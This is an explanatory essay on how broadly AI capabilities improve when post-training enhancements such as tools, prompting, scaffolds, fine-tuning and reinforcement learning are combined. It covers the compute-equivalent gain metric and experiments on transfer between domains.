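# How broad the gains are when several post-training enhancements are combined

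## What post-training enhancements are and why their combined breadth matters

Post-training enhancements are methods that improve an AI model after its initial training, at a small fraction of that training's cost. They include extra training on selected examples, access to a web browser, a better-worded request, software that leads the model through a long task, and a rule for picking the best of several answers. Many of these methods help with some tasks but not others. For example, a calculator improves a language model's arithmetic but not its translations. Developers usually apply several enhancements to the same model, and it is not obvious whether this makes the model better in general or only at a list of separate things. The difference matters for safety because people can keep enhancing a model after its developer has tested it for dangerous abilities and released it.

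### Initial training and what comes after it

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During initial training, or pretraining, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the model and adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The result is called a base model. Pretraining takes an enormous amount of computation ("compute"), which researchers measure in arithmetic operations, but it improves performance on a very wide range of tasks at once.

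The later stages are easiest to see in Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the computation used at each stage in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. After pretraining, the models were trained on curated data, then on longer texts, and then fine-tuned on worked-out reasoning. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. The reasoning version then went through two more stages: training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, these two stages took 96,561 processor-hours, about 8% of the total, compared with 1,120,912 for everything before them. Post-training's full share is somewhat higher, because the larger figure includes the fine-tuning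 on reasoning.

### Five types of enhancement

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys the post-training enhancements in use at the time and sorts them into five types.

- Tools: researchers teach a model to call on an outside program. Toolformer, a model with under 7 billion parameters, learned through fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, among other things.
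- Prompting: the user changes the text that goes into the model. In chain-of-thought prompting the text includes a few problems with their reasoning written out, and the model then writes out its own steps before it answers.
- Scaffolds: software around the model gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting. AutoGPT, an early example, had the model GPT-4 draw up a list of sub-tasks, put them in order, store them and carry them out.
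- Choosing among solutions: the model answers the same question many times and a rule decides which answer to submit. Under majority voting, if fifty attempts at a problem end in "5" and twenty end in "4", the system submits "5".
- Fine-tuning data: researchers produce more or better material for further training. The makers of Minerva, a model for mathematics and science, cleaned scientific papers in a way that kept the mathematical notation, which ordinary cleaning often strips out.

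The types overlap; an AI agent, for instance, usually combines a scaffold with tools and special prompts. Their costs differ. Davidson and colleagues put the one-time cost of fine-tuning at typically under 1% of the cost of pretraining, and sometimes under 0.01%. Prompting needs no training but can make each answer longer and therefore more expensive, and some scaffolds multiply the computation per answer by about a hundred. Even then, a single user pays very little compared with the tens of millions of dollars that pretraining a leading model already cost in 2023, so many people who could never train such a model can enhance one.

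### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning now plays a much larger role than it did in that survey. In 2022, reinforcement learning for language models mostly meant training against a second model that predicted which answers people would prefer. The newer variety uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model generates many attempts at each task, the program scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely, after which the cycle repeats. In Olmo 3, the attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and generating them used most of the energy in the reasoning model's last two training stages.

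The essay *How Well Does RL Scale* estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the total training cost of the first reasoning models. A more recent estimate for leading companies is much higher. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces figures from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, in which post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of all compute at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. Post-training would then take about 89% of the compute used for the two categories. These are outside estimates of how whole companies use their machines, and the latest quarters are projections. The most recent measured figure is from Olmo 3, where reinforcement learning took 17% of all compute, including experiments and failed runs.

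This growth makes the definition harder to apply, because a training run that costs as much as pretraining is no longer a cheap addition to a finished model. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes software for programmers, used more compute to post-train its coding model than had gone into pretraining the base. For a later version, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from another company, Moonshot, and says that 85% of the compute behind the result went into additional training and reinforcement learning. Both figures are the company's own. The definition excludes runs this expensive but includes the smaller ones that many more groups can afford. The large runs use the same technique, though, so their effect on a model's range of abilities is still evidence about what the technique can do.

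According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, so eighteen months of progress came from post-training alone. Pretraining figures that OpenAI later published roughly fit this account. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, predict text about equally well, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

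### The compute-equivalent gain

Ten more points on a mathematics test and ten more points on a test of general knowledge are not the same amount of progress, so raw scores give no way to compare a calculator with a search engine. Davidson and colleagues converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement on a given task as the enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

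1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide: CEG = *C′*/*C*.

Training should be compute-optimal in each case, meaning that no training run using less compute would have reached the same score. Otherwise, part of the ratio reflects compute wasted in training one of the models.

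Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations solves 40% of a set of algebra problems without a certain tool and 54% with it, and that models without the tool gain 20 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Gaining 14 points without the tool would take 10^(14/20), or about 5, times as much compute. A model without the tool would therefore need about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to reach 54%, so the tool's CEG is about 5.

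Researchers seldom have a full series of models to fit such a line. Often they have only two sizes and can establish only a lower bound. In one mathematics experiment that Davidson and colleagues use, a 6-billion-parameter model made 100 attempts and submitted the one that a second, fine-tuned model rated highest. It outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without this selection step. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train (assuming that compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters), so the CEG was above 26. Where Davidson and colleagues did fit a line, they sometimes had only two points, and the exponent in the formula turns a small error in the slope into a large error in the result.

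The CEG means little on some tasks. If extra training compute hardly helps with a task, *C′* becomes very large, and even a modest enhancement has a very large CEG. If no unenhanced model could do the task, for example because it involves operating laboratory equipment, *C′* does not exist.

A more important limit for judging breadth is that a CEG applies to only one task. Five times the pretraining compute would improve a model at almost everything, whereas an enhancement with a CEG of 5 in algebra may improve it only at algebra. Judging breadth therefore requires the enhancement's skill profile, a list of its gains on each task, including zeros and losses. Toolformer's profile, for example, ranges from no clear gain in translation to a CEG above 20 in arithmetic.

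### The question as it stood in 2023

Davidson and colleagues surveyed both general and narrow enhancements. They considered chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting fairly general, and said agent scaffolds help with planning and error-correction in many fields. Many other enhancements worked in only one domain. Since different narrow enhancements help with different tasks, they listed as future work the question of "how much more general the gains might be" when several are combined. They did not answer it. Their survey drew on published results and included no new experiments, and few of the studies it drew on had tested enhancements both singly and in combination.

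Davidson and colleagues asked how broad the combined gain could be because the answer could help policymakers better predict how much more dangerous a model might become. Their survey has examples of two ways this can happen. Harmful use can come with general competence, as when a general-purpose agent looked up a person on the internet and drafted a phishing email (a message meant to trick its reader into giving something away), though with several critical mistakes. It can also come from an ability someone has built in a specific field, as when another group connected GPT-4 to a robot that handles liquids, and the system planned and ran chemical syntheses. Tests before release cannot detect either danger if the enhancement does not exist yet, so Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety margin, with restrictions that take effect below the level judged dangerous.

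### Coverage and transfer

"Broad" can mean coverage or transfer, and the 2023 question does not distinguish them. Coverage is the share of tasks that improve, whatever the reason. A developer can raise it by adding narrow enhancements until most tasks have one. Transfer is improvement on tasks the enhancement was not built or trained for. An average score can hide the difference, as three invented enhancements show. The numbers are gains in percentage points, and the column for A and B together assumes their gains add.

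| Task | A: trained on arithmetic and coding | B: trained on translation and legal questions | A and B together | C: trained on arithmetic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | +10 | 0 | +10 | +16 |
| Coding | +10 | 0 | +10 | +8 |
| Translation | 0 | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Legal questions | 0 | +10 | +10 | +8 |
| Planning a laboratory experiment | 0 | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| Average gain | +4 | +4 | +8 | +8 |
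| Tasks improved | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Tasks improved without training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A and B together have the same average and coverage as C. They differ only in the bottom row, which requires knowing what each enhancement was trained on. The comparison also depends on which tasks are included. Without the laboratory task, A and B together would average 10 points and improve every task, while C would average 8. A test made up of tasks that developers train for will make a collection of narrow gains look broader than it is.

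The difference matters to anyone worried about the laboratory task. With A and B, the model's performance on that task stays the same until somebody builds an enhancement for it. One can ask who would want to build one, what data and equipment they would need and what it would cost, and one can watch for signs of the attempt. With C, a team that wanted better arithmetic has also made the model better at planning experiments, perhaps without knowing it, since the team had no reason to test for that. Transfer can therefore create danger in fields that nobody was working on, whereas coverage creates it only in fields where someone has made the effort.

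Some of the breadth of current models appears to come from training them on many separate domains. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes the trade in reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a task and receives a score. A vendor might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants to write the marking scheme. Because one environment often serves only one domain, developers buy large numbers of them. The article reports on this market but doesn't measure transfer between domains, which could also be contributing. The domains it names include biology and cybersecurity as well as finance and law, which shows that coverage can reach sensitive fields for ordinary commercial reasons.

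The need for effort to adapt an enhancement to a new domain offers little protection when that effort is small. Davidson and colleagues note that a narrow enhancement often has an obvious counterpart in another domain. For example, training a second model to rate solutions began with school mathematics, and they suggest that a model could be trained in the same way to rate instructions for biological experiments.

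## Measuring which tasks a single enhancement improves

Researchers have to compare the same model with and without an enhancement on many kinds of tasks to find out which ones it improves. Published results seldom allow this, because a method's inventors mostly test it on tasks where they expect it to work. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended controlled experiments on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) chosen in advance.

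### The procedure

A measurement that gives a usable profile has five parts:

1. Fix the base model and change nothing except the enhancement.
2. Choose the tasks and the way of scoring them before seeing any results.
3. Include tasks that the method's developers did not have in mind.
4. Give both versions the same computation per answer, or report how much each one used.
5. Record every change with its margin of error, including zeros and losses.

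Even with a fixed base model, a single training run can be misleading because some of its gains may be peculiar to that run. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) collected different groups' reinforcement-learning runs from two starting models, eight from one and ten from the other, and tested them all on the same held-out problems. Independent runs from the same model tended to improve on the same problems. The results of existing runs were also a better predictor of which problems would improve than signals available before training, such as how often the starting model already solved them. Both starting models had only 1.5 billion parameters.

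Testing a method only on the kind of task it was designed for can greatly overstate how much it improves other tasks. *ArgGYM* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on generated logic puzzles about rules and their exceptions. The model gained 29.6 points on combinations of puzzle type and difficulty that were absent from training. The researchers also ran thirteen outside benchmarks, and on the three with the longest answers, which cover science, coding and general reasoning, the model gained between 2.6 and 5.4 points. These figures come from one training run.

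Computation per answer matters because the unenhanced model could have used it too, for instance through majority voting. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the number of attempts and the length of the reasoning can change the same model's score, so a benchmark report must state the exact model version and how it produced its answers. The extra computation is often large. In the conversational tests in *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), letting two models think before answering raised most scores but made the output 3.7 times as long for one model and 5.5 times as long for the other. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), hidden reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost of running a reasoning model.

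Whether to equalise this cost or only report it depends on the purpose. A company that serves millions of answers needs to know how much improvement it gets for the same money. For dangerous abilities, an equal-cost comparison can understate the risk, because someone who needs only one answer can easily afford the extra computation.

Margins of error matter most in a count of how many tasks improved. An enhancement with no effect will still seem to improve about half of them, because scores vary by chance. On a test of 1,000 questions with a score near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so a one-point rise is weak evidence of a real improvement. The count therefore needs a threshold, set in advance, below which a change is treated as zero.

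### A controlled example

*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this procedure. It measures how much a small model gains from fine-tuning on worked-out reasoning instead of plain answers. A large "teacher" model answered every prompt twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, so the two sets of training data differed only in format. The researchers then fine-tuned base models of five sizes on each set and tested them on 18 benchmarks. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, from using reasoning instead of plain answers when the training prompts were mathematical.

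| Type of test | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open-ended | −5.3 | +3.2 | +12.0 | +14.0 | +14.9 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | −8.2 | +2.2 | +7.0 | +8.4 | +7.6 |
| General, open-ended | −23.6 | −12.5 | −11.2 | −6.1 | −1.6 |
| General, multiple choice | −14.9 | −8.1 | −0.5 | +6.6 | +8.7 |

(B = billion parameters)

A 3-billion-parameter model gained 7 to 12 points on mathematics but lost 11 points on general open-ended questions, a loss that testing only mathematics would have missed. At 14 billion parameters, the same data helped on three of the four types of test and did little harm on the other, so the pattern of gains and losses measured on a small model may not hold for a large one.

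It matters as much whether models are compared at equal size or at equal compute. Across the mathematical and general prompts, reasoning data gave the higher score in 28 of 40 comparisons between models of equal size. At equal compute, however, a larger model trained on plain answers usually did as well or better. On general multiple-choice tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on plain answers used a fifth of the training compute to match a 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning data. Reasoning data was competitive only on open-ended tasks in models with at least 7 billion parameters.

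This count includes fine-tuning but not the pretraining of the base models. That suits someone who can download a larger base model for free. The CEG is a ratio of total training compute, so the same reasoning data could look inefficient by this count and still have a large CEG.

Answer format was a better predictor than subject of whether reasoning was worth the extra compute. To check this, Boizard and colleagues added one open-ended and one multiple-choice test in each of law, coding and physics. Tests should normally be chosen in advance, but adding these after seeing the pattern was a sensible way to separate the effect of format from that of subject. The result suggests that a profile listing only subjects can miss what the gains depend on.

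### Profiles of methods from 2020 to 2023

Davidson and colleagues calculated compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) for methods tested on models from 2020 to 2023. Those models are now obsolete, so the figures are better evidence of how much an enhancement's gains can vary across tasks than of how large a gain to expect today.

| Enhancement | Largest gains (CEG) | Smaller gains (CEG) | Little or no gain |
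|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Above 20: facts, arithmetic, questions about dates | Above 7: question answering | Translation |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Above 67: a letter puzzle; about 9: two sets of mathematics problems and one commonsense test | Below 9: other mathematics and commonsense tests | Most non-mathematical tests in later work |
| InstructGPT | Above 3,900: preference of human raters | Above 130: truthfulness and summarising | Many language benchmarks |

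Toolformer outperformed GPT-3 on facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. Toolformer could also use a translation program but evidently didn't get a similar gain from it, so having a tool for a task may not improve performance on that task.

Chain-of-thought prompting isn't tied to any subject, but its gains were uneven. The first estimates used Google's PaLM models. On two sets of mathematical word problems, the prompt improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model did, which gives a CEG of about 9. Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a newer family of models and found CEGs of only 1.2 to 2 on seven mostly non-mathematical benchmarks.

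*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), a larger study, is consistent with the lower figures. It pooled results from over 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting helped a lot in mathematics and logic but much less elsewhere. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering many subjects, models were almost as accurate when they answered directly, unless the question or response contained an equals sign.

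InstructGPT is GPT-3 after OpenAI fine-tuned it on examples of people following instructions and then trained it on human preferences between answers. The figure of 3,900 measures how often human raters preferred its answers, which is what the preference training was meant to improve. It was calculated by multiplying two separate bounds, 30 for the examples and 130 for the preference training. On three benchmarks of truthfulness and summarising, a version with 1.3 billion parameters outperformed the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so the CEG was above 130. Performance on many other language benchmarks changed little or not at all.

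Gains can vary widely within one task. RETRO lets a model look up similar passages in a database while it predicts the next word. The method had a CEG of 43 on a collection of Wikipedia articles but almost no effect on two other sets of text.

### Epoch AI's study of reasoning training

Reasoning training appears to have had a broader effect than most of these methods. It uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research institute Epoch AI estimated its CEG in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), mainly by comparing OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o.

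They first fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, relating the pretraining compute of models in one family to their scores on a benchmark. A sigmoid flattens at both ends, as benchmark scores do near 0% and 100%. They then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's training compute to get the CEG.

In its simplest form the curve is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *x*₀))), where *p* is the score as a fraction, *x* is the base-10 logarithm of compute, *x*₀ is the point where the score reaches 50%, and *k* is the steepness. Solving for *x* gives *x* = *x*₀ + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*k*. If the ordinary model lies on the curve with score *p* and the reasoning model scores *p\**, then

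CEG = 10^((ln(*p\**/(1 − *p\**)) − ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)))/*k*).

Suppose that *k* is 1.5 and that reasoning training raises a score from 50% to 80%. The two logarithms differ by 1.39, so the estimate is 10^(1.39/1.5), or about 8.4. The formula is very sensitive near the top of the curve. If the reasoning model scores 98% instead of 95%, the estimate becomes 4.3 times as large, whereas going from 50% to 53% would multiply it by only 1.2.

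On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, o1 had a CEG of about 9 relative to GPT-4o. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on Mock AIME and MATH Level 5, two sets of competition math problems, and with other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. Training the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute than training the models they were compared with.

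Ho and Berg describe these estimates as highly uncertain. They had few data points for each curve, and companies do not always disclose which base model a reasoning model was built on. For example, o3 may come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. They also did not account for other improvements in training methods over the same period, and some models may have been trained on test questions. The factor of ten is best treated as a rough estimate of the gain on mathematics and science tests.

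Part of the gain comes from longer answers. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and attributed the gain about equally to training and to thinking time. The two factors multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain would be a little over threefold for each. *How Well Does RL Scale* attributes most of the early gain to longer thinking. The two estimates may differ partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking off, and Ho and Berg count that extra length as training. Turning extended thinking on lengthened its output by a further factor of 10 to 20.

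To judge breadth, Ho and Berg compared the average scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models on every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection that had results for matched pairs of the two. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the rest improved by more than 5 points. The comparison shows how many benchmarks improved, but it does not separate transfer from direct training, and averaging over several pairs can hide a loss in any one of them.

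Reasoning models far exceeded the earlier trend on Mock AIME. They made little difference on GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken, or on a benchmark of creative fiction. This may be because a program can check an answer in mathematics but not the quality of a story, and because companies have put more effort into mathematics. According to another Epoch AI essay, scoring enough attempts for reinforcement learning is slow and expensive for a task such as video editing.

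The explanation doesn't fit every case. Reasoning models also improved on VPCT, another test that uses images, and several outperformed the larger GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open questions. Ho and Berg think ease of checking matters but say it is still hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a given benchmark.

### Measurements from 2026

Several recent models can be set either to think before answering or to answer at once. Comparing the two settings isolates the effect of thinking time, but not the effect of the training that made the thinking useful. *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026) compares the two settings of Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, on identical questions. Thinking raised the score on the mathematics part of Praxis, an American exam for teachers, by 26.1 points and lengthened each answer by about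 3,800 characters. On the exam's teaching questions, it raised the score by 0.9 points and lengthened each answer by about 5,800 characters. With thinking on, scores fell by 2.1 points on the teaching questions of another exam and by 1.7 points in a structured interview. These losses are small enough to be due to chance, but thinking clearly did not help on these tasks as it did in mathematics.

Thinking also has mixed effects on simple tasks. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), it helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on a dataset with many emotion labels, but it made results worse in 36% to 57% of comparisons on simpler sentiment tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes. It made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks where the model's scores were already close to the maximum. Such high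 scores leave little room for a gain, so these tests can make an enhancement's benefits look narrower than they are.

Counting improved tasks can make an enhancement's gains look broader than they are. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) presents an enhancement for models that do not reason before answering. On general reasoning tests, it improved 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark (80%). Most of the gains were between 0.1 and 3.2 points, so requiring a gain of at least two points would probably exclude many of them.

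Medical training improved one model's scores much more on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical version of the open model Gemma-4-31B, trained partly by reinforcement learning in which a marking scheme determined the reward. With thinking on, it scored 27.68 points higher than the original on HealthBench Hard, a set of open-ended health questions also graded with marking schemes. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the changes were between −0.16 and +0.26 points. The model may mainly have learned to write the kind of answer that earns marks, or the multiple-choice tests may have left little room for improvement. In either case, testing only one of the two formats would have given a very misleading picture of what the training improved.

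Trends over time support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of progress. On three of them, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, but all three concentrate on mathematics and programming. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that has not been a focus of recent reinforcement learning. A program can check WeirdML results too, which suggests that automatic checking is not enough for a task to benefit. This evidence is limited because WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The comparison also reflects several changes at once, including more reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

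### Errors that distort a profile

Davidson and colleagues got a misleading CEG on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, because extra training compute did not improve the score. In the newer model family, the 175-billion-parameter model did worse than the 52-billion-parameter one, so the fitted line sloped downwards and gave chain-of-thought prompting a CEG of 0.05. That CEG would mean the prompt was very harmful, but it raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. A fitted line can also inflate a CEG. For Minerva's fine-tuning on scientific papers, a direct comparison of two models on a hard mathematics benchmark gave a CEG above 67, while a fitted line gave 1,700. An extreme CEG alongside an ordinary change in score is a warning sign, so researchers should publish both, along with the curve for unenhanced models.

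Under-trained comparison models also inflate the CEG. All the PaLM models were trained on 780 billion tokens, which is almost 100 tokens per parameter for the smallest model but only 1.4 for the largest, far too few to get the best from its training compute. A better-trained large model would have scored higher for the same compute, so chain-of-thought prompting would have matched a smaller increase in training compute. This probably explains part of the drop in CEG from about 9 to between 1.2 and 2, although the second set of tests was also less mathematical. Readers can check for under-training by dividing training tokens by parameters for each model in the comparison.

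Comparing models from different families has a similar problem, since they differ in design and training data as well as in compute. Toolformer's bound of 20 depends on such a comparison. A CEG may also change with model size. RETRO's was 8 for a model with 172 million parameters and 17 for one with 425 million, both on the same text, so a single figure is weak evidence about much larger models.

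Benchmark choice can mislead even if every calculation is correct. Researchers who invent a method have a reason to report the tests on which it does well. They are also more likely to include a larger unenhanced model, which a CEG calculation needs, when the comparison is flattering. This selection shows up when others test the method more widely and the typical gain shrinks, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting. It also shows up when success is measured by what the training rewarded, as with InstructGPT's raters.

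A benchmark collection can be unrepresentative even if nobody chose it to favour a particular method. Tests with definite answers are more common because they are easier to build and score, and reasoning training also works best on them. Ho and Berg give this as a reason for caution about their finding that only about 10% of benchmarks showed no improvement. Suppose that 80 of 100 benchmarks have definite answers and all of them improve, while only 10 of the other 20 do. Coverage is then 90%. If 70% of the tasks in a job lack definite answers and the same rates apply, coverage for that job is only 65%. Reporting the two groups separately lets readers redo this calculation for any mix of tasks.

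## Testing whether training in one domain improves others

To separate transfer from direct training, researchers need an experiment in which they control the training data. A skill profile, like Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning models, does not separate the two. Controlled experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that transfer happens but is uneven. It is often stronger in one direction than in the other, and training in one domain sometimes makes a model worse at others.

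### How the test works

Suppose that researchers want to know whether training in domain A improves a model in domain B. They need to:

1. Train a copy of the model on A only.
2. Check that the training data contain nothing that resembles B.
3. Measure B before and after the training.
4. Train a control, which is another copy of the same starting model, on an equal amount of data from some other domain, and measure B again.

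The control matters because almost any further training can raise a score. A model may just learn to format its answers the way the scoring program expects. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on generated puzzles, reports that rewards jumped early in training because the model learned the answer format. Using the right format earned a fifth of the reward given for a correct answer.

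For example, a model might score 40% on B at the start and 48% after training on A, while the control scores 45%. The total gain is 8 points, but only 3 of them are specific to A. The other 5 are also a real improvement if both kinds of training made the model reason more carefully, but they don't help a human reader if the training only taught the model to put its answer where the scoring program reads it.

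Checking the training data for material from the test domain is difficult because domain names are imprecise. A set of programming exercises may contain number theory, for instance, so higher mathematics scores after training on it would not be clear evidence of transfer. Most starting models were also pretrained on plenty of material from the test domain. The test therefore measures what the new training adds, and a gain may mean that the model now makes better use of knowledge it already had.

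Training another copy directly on B gives the result a scale:

transfer ratio = (B score after training on A − starting score) / (B score after training on B − starting score).

A ratio of 0 means no transfer, and a ratio of 1 means that training on A helped on B as much as training on B did. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) report results in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that allow this calculation in both directions. They fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen3-14B base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked-out reasoning, and another on about 20,000 programming problems.

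| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After programming | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.7% | 66.0% | 60.3% | 0.89 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5% | 55.1% | 66.9% | 0.60 |

Training on programming examples produced almost nine-tenths of the mathematics gain. The ratios are rough because the two datasets came from different collections and may differ in quality. But small differences in data can't easily explain transfer this large.

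### Office work and software engineering

A more surprising case comes from Surge AI, a company that supplies training data. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. The tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, and a successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

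Ritchie and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, because the starting model rarely completed enough of a task to learn from rewards. They then used reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per task and a reward equal to the share of the marking criteria each attempt met.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 office tasks kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
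| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions correctly) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing problems in real software) | 20.5% | 26.3% |

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, so a rise of 5.8 points is a net gain of about 42 tasks. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the starting model had failed, so it must also have failed about 35 that the starting model had solved. The net gain is unlikely to be due to chance differences between tasks, but it comes from a single training run on a single model.

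Ritchie and colleagues attribute the gain to the model becoming better, during long tasks, at choosing the next goal, keeping track of what it had found, following the original requirements and checking its results. In one software task, the starting model replaced some old functions and confirmed that the new ones existed, but did not look for other code that still relied on the old ones. The trained model found that code and updated it. A similar difference appeared in an office task about a library catalogue, where the starting model worked from a 44-book extract without checking that it covered the whole catalogue.

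Statistics from all the software tasks fit this account. The share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average solution shrank from 415.5 added lines to 111.7. Repeated material also fell from 22.5% to 14.3% of what the model retrieved.

Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that these changes accompany the gain but do not establish its cause. They did not vary the features of the office tasks to see which mattered, and they did not train a control on an equal amount of software work. They compared cases in detail only for tasks that the model had newly solved, so the comparisons cannot explain the 35 or so that it newly failed. The published scores cover only the starting and finished models, so the better working habits could have come from imitating Kimi K2.6, from reinforcement learning or from both. The office data would have improved software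 engineering under any of these explanations, but which other training would do the same depends on which explanation is right.

### How the choice of tests changes the result

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOW CODE HELPS DIFFERENT TASKS?*, tested whether training on code improves answers to questions about other subjects. They grouped Python exercises into ten categories by the kind of computation in the solution, such as sorting or processing text. They then fine-tuned six models separately on 1,706 examples from each category and compared the 60 resulting models with the original six. Five of the tests covered school-level subjects, finance, law and medical calculations, and another six covered programming and mathematics.

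All 60 trained models improved on the average of the five question-answering tests. Other ways of counting give much weaker results.

| What must improve | Trained models that improved (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Average of the five question-answering tests | 60 |
| The same average without ARC-Challenge | 57 |
| The same average without ScienceQA | 56 |
| The same average without either of them | 45 |
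| Every one of the five tests | 35 |
| Average of all eleven tests | 44 |
| Average of the six programming and mathematics tests | 24 |

The counts for single tests and reduced averages come from one training run per model, and the counts for the two larger averages come from three runs. ARC-Challenge and ScienceQA, the two school-level tests, account for much of the improvement. Without them, the mean gain falls from 1.65 points to 0.81, and all ten versions of Qwen1.5-7B score lower than before training.

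The last row is the oddest, because code training helped more reliably on other subjects than on programming and mathematics. Some of the programming losses may reflect how the programs were assembled more than the model's ability, since several failed solutions had a missing helper function or the wrong indentation after assembly.

Sixty improvements out of sixty is also weaker evidence than it appears. The ten versions of each model share one starting score, so if that score happened to be low, all ten would seem to improve. Yu and colleagues ran no significance tests and trained no control on anything other than code. Every category of code raised Qwen2.5-7B's question-answering average by a similar amount, from 43.3% to between 45.8% and 46.8%. This could mean that code in general is useful, or that almost any fine-tuning of this kind would have the same effect.

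A limit on answer length can also create or remove an apparent gain. Yu and colleagues trained 30 more models on larger selections of the same code and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a limit of 256 tokens per answer, 16 of the 30 beat their starting models, but only 6 did with a limit of 1,024. Training had shortened the answers, so the tighter limit probably lowered the starting models' scores more. Even without this training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.7 points higher with the longer limit.

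### Reinforcement learning in separate domains

Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train a model on one kind of problem and then tested it on others. *REASONING GYM* tested a 3-billion-parameter model on categories it had not seen in training, with three runs per comparison. Training on logic improved reasoning about graphs by 9.1%, and training on games improved algebra by 21.8%. The model trained on games remained poor at games, so it may have learned something more general than how to play them, such as how to present an answer.

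*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) also reports transfer from puzzles to mathematics. Training a base model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, raised its score on the MATH500 test to 68.4%, close to the 69.0% of its developer's instruction-tuned version. Training on puzzles often made programming worse. Training on code helped the instruction-tuned version with other kinds of reasoning but sometimes held back the base model.

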